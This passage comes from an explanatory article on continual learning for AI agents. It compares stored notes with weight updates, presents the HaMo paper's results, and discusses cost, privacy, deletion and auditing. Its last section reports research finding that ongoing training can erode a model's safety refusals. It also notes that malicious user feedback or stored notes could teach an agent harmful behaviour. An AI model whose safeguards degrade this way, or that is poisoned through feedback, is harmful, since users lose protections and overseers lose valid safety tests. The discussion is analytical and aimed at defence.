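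Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was neither new nor a breakthrough, and that Google's researchers are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to supply prepared data, whereas a system that learned as people do would collect its own data and identify the problem it faced. This criticism applies to most of the methods above, which also start from documents or demonstrations that somebody has chosen. Google's tests measured how well the model retained what it had learned, not whether it could pick up new skills in realistic work. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of Nested Learning, doubts that his method is enough alone. The largest model built entirely on it had 1.3 billion weights.

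### Live learning in products

Transformer gives the social media feed as an example of a product that already learns continuously, adjusting to each user's behaviour in real time. Nathan Lambert fears the effect of giving companies a rapid, personalised feedback loop of this kind, and would rather they didn't offer continual learning to the public.

The companies behind the leading language models still keep the weights frozen after release. According to Transformer, a practical reason is that if a chatbot learned from every user's feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would eventually make it forget its original training.

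Separate weights for each user would also be inefficient. A server normally handles many users' requests together because they all use the same weights, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that separate weights would prevent this. The essay predicts that weight updates will appear first where a company can compute them offline and share them among many users, for example to keep a model up to date with the news. Later, large firms might pay for a model continually trained on their code, documents and internal messages.

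### Dividing the work between notes and weights

Several researchers propose combining notes and training. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (ICML 2026) suggests using the context to adapt quickly and collect knowledge, and the weights to make slower, stable changes in ability. Under this approach, the retailer's agent would keep "prices are in cents" in a note, and training would gradually make it better at investigating unfamiliar databases.

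*Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (Bi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system, called HaMo. A language model condenses each expert solution into a card with the task, the starting conditions and an outline of the strategy. The agent can search all the cards immediately. HaMo also occasionally trains a LoRA adapter on a selection of the full solutions.

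HaMo selects solutions whose cards would help with many other tasks and skips those that add little. Suppose card A would help with tasks 1 to 10, card B with tasks 2 to 10, and card C with tasks 11 to 13. HaMo selects A's solution first and then C's, because A already covers all of B's tasks. During training, the model has the relevant cards in its context, so it practises using advice instead of only memorising solutions. HaMo also mixes in solutions from earlier stages.

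In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B learned simulated science tasks, then household tasks, and finally online shopping. The table gives its scores out of 100 after the last stage.

| Method | Science | Household | Shopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 37.6 | 44.5 | 45.7 |
| Cards only | 39.4 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
| Training only | 24.6 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| HaMo | 52.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 |

Training alone had raised the science score to 54.0 after the first stage, but the later stages lowered it below the untrained model's score. HaMo ended with the same science score it had after the first stage. In one shopping task, HaMo retrieved an advice card from a purchase with a $70 limit, but the agent correctly checked the price against the current customer's $60 limit.

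However, the training-only version also lacked replay, so replay may explain much of HaMo's advantage. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated its effect. The cards also contained much less detail than the whole attempts that worked so well in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, and the agent learned from expert solutions that a deployed agent would rarely have. HaMo did not eliminate forgetting. When the model learned shopping first, its science score fell from 55.2 to 47.4 after the household stage.

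### Cost, privacy and deletion

Writing a note takes almost no computation, but the model uses some each time it reads the note. Training an adapter takes more computation at first, then little per question. Suppose training takes as much computation as reading 50 million tokens, and the adapter replaces notes that add 2,000 tokens to each question. The adapter would need to answer 25,000 questions to save as much computation as its training used, which takes 25 days at 1,000 questions a day. If the retailer's facts change every week, each adapter goes out of date before then.

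Privacy is easier to protect with notes, because the software can restrict a note to the customer it concerns. An adapter trained on all customers' conversations affects every customer's answers and might reveal one customer's details to another. A separate adapter for each customer avoids this, but then no customer benefits from what the agent learned from the others.

If a customer asks the retailer to erase a complaint, the retailer can delete the record from a store of notes, along with anything derived from it. A complaint trained into weights has no single location. Lin and colleagues found that a fact in their model typically involved 100 to 500 memory slots, and other facts may use the same ones. The surest way to erase it is to discard the adapter and train a new one without the complaint, so the retailer still has to store the text of all its other training records.

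Hypernetworks offer a compromise. As *vSFT* points out, a company can store and edit its lessons as text and generate an adapter from that text only when it needs one. To remove a lesson, it deletes its text and regenerates the adapter.

Notes are also easier to inspect. An auditor can read "prices are in cents" and may be able to trace it to the conversation it came from, but she has to test the model to find out what an adapter has learned. Liu warns that a model with several learning systems running in parallel becomes hard to control, because nobody knows which one made a mistake.

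A company can undo all of an adapter's effects by removing it, but undoing just one is harder. If the retailer has trained the same adapter every night and discovers in May that the agent learned something wrong in March, restoring the version from before the mistake also discards everything the agent has learned since. If the agent had stored what it learned as notes instead, an administrator could delete the wrong one and keep the rest.

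### Safety tests on a model that keeps changing

At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that machine-learning students are taught to keep training and testing strictly separate. A model that keeps learning after release mixes the two, so "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore" (quoted in Transformer).

Hou and colleagues cite some evidence for this concern. On the TRACE benchmark, training models on a series of new tasks weakened their safety training as well as their general abilities. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how a model that reliably refuses a harmful request might stop refusing if later learning leads it to classify the request differently.

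The severity of the problem depends partly on how often the weights change. The retailer could run safety tests on each night's adapter before installing it. Nobody could do that for a model that updates itself every 1,000 tokens, so its operator would have to monitor its behaviour during use and restrict what the updates can change.

Amodei, who doubts that continual learning is necessary, told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that perhaps the way to make AI systems safe is not to have them learn continually. Millions of copies of today's agents may meet a million different situations, he said, but they are all the same agent, so their alignment is constant. He said learning on the job would bring new alignment problems, and suggested that an international treaty might rule it out. He was very sceptical that such a treaty would work, but thought the idea "doesn't seem dead on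 arrival".

An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, and stored notes can carry harmful input from one session into later ones. A company that freezes the weights therefore still has to test its agent with the notes it has collected, and repeat those tests as the notes change.
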